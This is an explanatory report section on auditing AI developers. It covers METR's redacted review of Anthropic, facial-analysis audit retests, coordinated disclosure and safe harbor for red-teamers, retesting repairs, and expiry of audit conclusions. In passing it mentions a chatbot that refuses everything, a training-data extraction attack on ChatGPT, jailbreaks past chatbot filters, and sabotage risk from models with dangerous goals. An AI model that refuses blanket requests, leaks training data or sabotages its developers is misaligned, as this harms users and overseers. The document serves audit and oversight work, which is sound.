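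Midway through METR's audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the decision doesn't imply that it was about to find something embarrassing. But the split would show how seriously Anthropic takes safety when safety competes with capabilities for computing power, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

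Short summaries also leave out qualifications that METR did publish. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extended to other work.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted report and state whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Redactions could expire, since a research method that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. Anthropic could then publish what it had removed.

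### Does publication lead to repair?

The best-known evidence comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. All three made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies about the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

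Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
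| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had improved, and they were more accurate than the two unnamed ones. This suggests that publicity helped but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too, and the named companies may already have been planning upgrades. Five companies are also too few to rule out chance differences. Amazon disputed its result, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version and that guessing gender is a different task from recognizing a person.

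IBM's case shows why someone other than the developer should do the retest. After the first audit, IBM announced that its new version made errors on only 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women in its own set of similar photographs. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent in their retest. The difference may come from the photographs or the settings, but anyone who read only IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was almost solved.

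A company can fix what an audit measured while related products keep similar defects. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 algorithms that match faces to identities. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley and colleagues tested how well commercial and academic systems found faces in degraded photographs, and found more errors on people with darker skin and on older people. These tasks differ from guessing gender, so the results don't show that the earlier repairs failed. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature.

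Publicity can also change the behavior of companies that the auditor hasn't named. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases about serious workplace safety violations in the United States. The safety agency issued them when a fine exceeded a cutoff, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below it. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had far fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

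Those workplaces knew that an inspector could visit them next, and that the agency would publish what it found. AI developers that never invite a reviewer face less of this pressure. Similarly, Amazon and Kairos may have had little reason to worry about *Gender Shades* because nobody had announced that their products would be in the next test.

When publication leads to changes, readers should still be able to see what was wrong. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's February section on automated research, but recommended that readers use the review of the original. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic would have looked better at writing risk reports than it was.

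### Flaws that outsiders report uninvited

Many people find defects in AI systems without being hired to look for them. In 2023, researchers found that a simple request could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI on August 30, waited 90 days and then published. This is *coordinated disclosure*, a practice from computer security in which the finder gives the company time to repair a flaw before telling the public. Publishing immediately would help attackers, but without a deadline the company could leave users exposed indefinitely.

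The same researchers warned that blocking their particular request would not stop the model from memorizing its training data. An auditor who retests only that request might therefore close the finding while the underlying flaw remains.

AI developers have often lacked a clear process for handling reports of flaws. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023, it paid for ordinary security flaws but excluded problems with what its models wrote. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that accept more than security problems, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system matters because developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one model may also exist in competing models. If a researcher found a way past Northmere's filters,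 for example, a coordinating center could tell other developers before the public learned of it.

Researchers also need legal protection. Safety testers have to try to get around a model's safeguards, but many companies' terms of service forbid this. A company could close a tester's account or sue, and US laws against computer hacking and bypassing digital locks may add to the risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask companies for a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

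A company's safe harbor can't bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the department can withdraw that policy, and someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption from the law on digital locks that would cover research into bias and other harms of generative AI. A statute that protected all good-faith testing would give researchers more certainty than company promises.

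Companies reasonably worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. A safe harbor can require people to stop once they have shown a flaw exists, avoid other users' data, and report the flaw promptly. Someone who copies customer records for a month would then get no protection.

### Checking the repair

Northmere says it has fixed the weakness in its chatbot. In the auditor's original test, the chatbot complied with 27 (9 percent) of 300 harmful requests placed in realistic conversations. Northmere repeats those requests after the repair, and the chatbot complies with 3 (1 percent). The auditor then writes 300 new requests of the same kind, and the chatbot complies with 21 (7 percent).

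Chance could easily explain the difference between 27 and 21, so it is weak evidence of a real improvement. Northmere probably trained the chatbot on the original requests. The auditor should therefore keep some test cases private and write new ones for each retest. She also has to decide in advance what result would close the finding. If she wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the chatbot has to refuse 299 new requests in a row. She should also test ordinary requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass.

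Until the repair passes, the finding should stay on a list of open findings, with its owner, deadline and current evidence. A fix that the company reports should have a different label from one that the auditor has confirmed. When METR published its findings, for example, OpenAI had reported repairs to its monitoring of internal agents, but METR had not confirmed them.

GAO publishes the status of its recommendations, and agencies typically carry out about three-quarters of them within four years. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI developers. Northmere's auditor had a 0.3 chance of finding and reporting a breach. If Northmere repaired three-quarters of the reported breaches instead of half, the value of the audit would rise from 0.15 to 0.225 without the auditor finding any more breaches.

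If a company decides that a repair costs too much, a named executive should accept the risk in writing, and the auditor should keep the finding in later reports so that readers can see the decision. Without such a record, Northmere could keep missing deadlines until the people who remembered the problem had left.

If the owner misses a deadline for a critical finding, the auditor should tell the board, preferably a committee whose members don't work for the company. The Yellow Book adds a further step for organizations that receive government money. If management fails to respond properly to serious lawbreaking, and the people who oversee management also fail to act after the auditor informs them, the auditor reports directly to the agency that provides the money. An AI audit contract could similarly allow the auditor to contact a regulator after, say, 30 days without action on a critical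 finding. The company should agree to this before the audit starts, because it will be much less willing once there is something to report.

### When a conclusion expires

Even a correct conclusion becomes unreliable as the system changes. Anthropic's first sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted in its 2025 review. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 made this more precise by listing *load-bearing claims*, facts that must stay true for the assessment to cover a later model. METR mostly agreed with the list but wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

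This claim could become false even if Anthropic doesn't change the model. An auditor therefore has to watch how customers use a system as well as how its developer updates it.

Similarity to an earlier model is also a weak reason to extend a conclusion about that model to a new one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After seeing private information about the changes, METR thought they might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behavior to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. A customer who knew only the version numbers might have assumed the changes were small.

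For Northmere's chatbot, the auditor could state that her conclusion ends when any of the following happens:

- Northmere trains the model further, even for a short time.
- It gives the chatbot a new tool, such as web search.
- It relaxes a filter or sends requests to another model.
- A serious incident contradicts a claim on which the conclusion depends.
- Six months pass.

Some changes should not require a new audit. If Northmere trained the model for two more days to correct its Norwegian grammar, it could rerun the biology test and the filter tests, and the auditor could extend its conclusion to the new model if the results stayed the same. The auditor should choose these tests in advance and check the results, because Northmere would otherwise decide for itself whether the new model was similar enough to the old one.

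The time limit covers changes that nobody reports, and a short limit matters more when progress is faster. If progress at Anthropic is now 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, as METR's benchmark estimate suggests, six months now brings about as much progress as eleven months did then. The ends of METR's confidence interval give a range of 9 to 17 months. An auditor who wants to keep the amount of progress between examinations as small as it was under annual audits in 2025 would therefore have to return about every six months.
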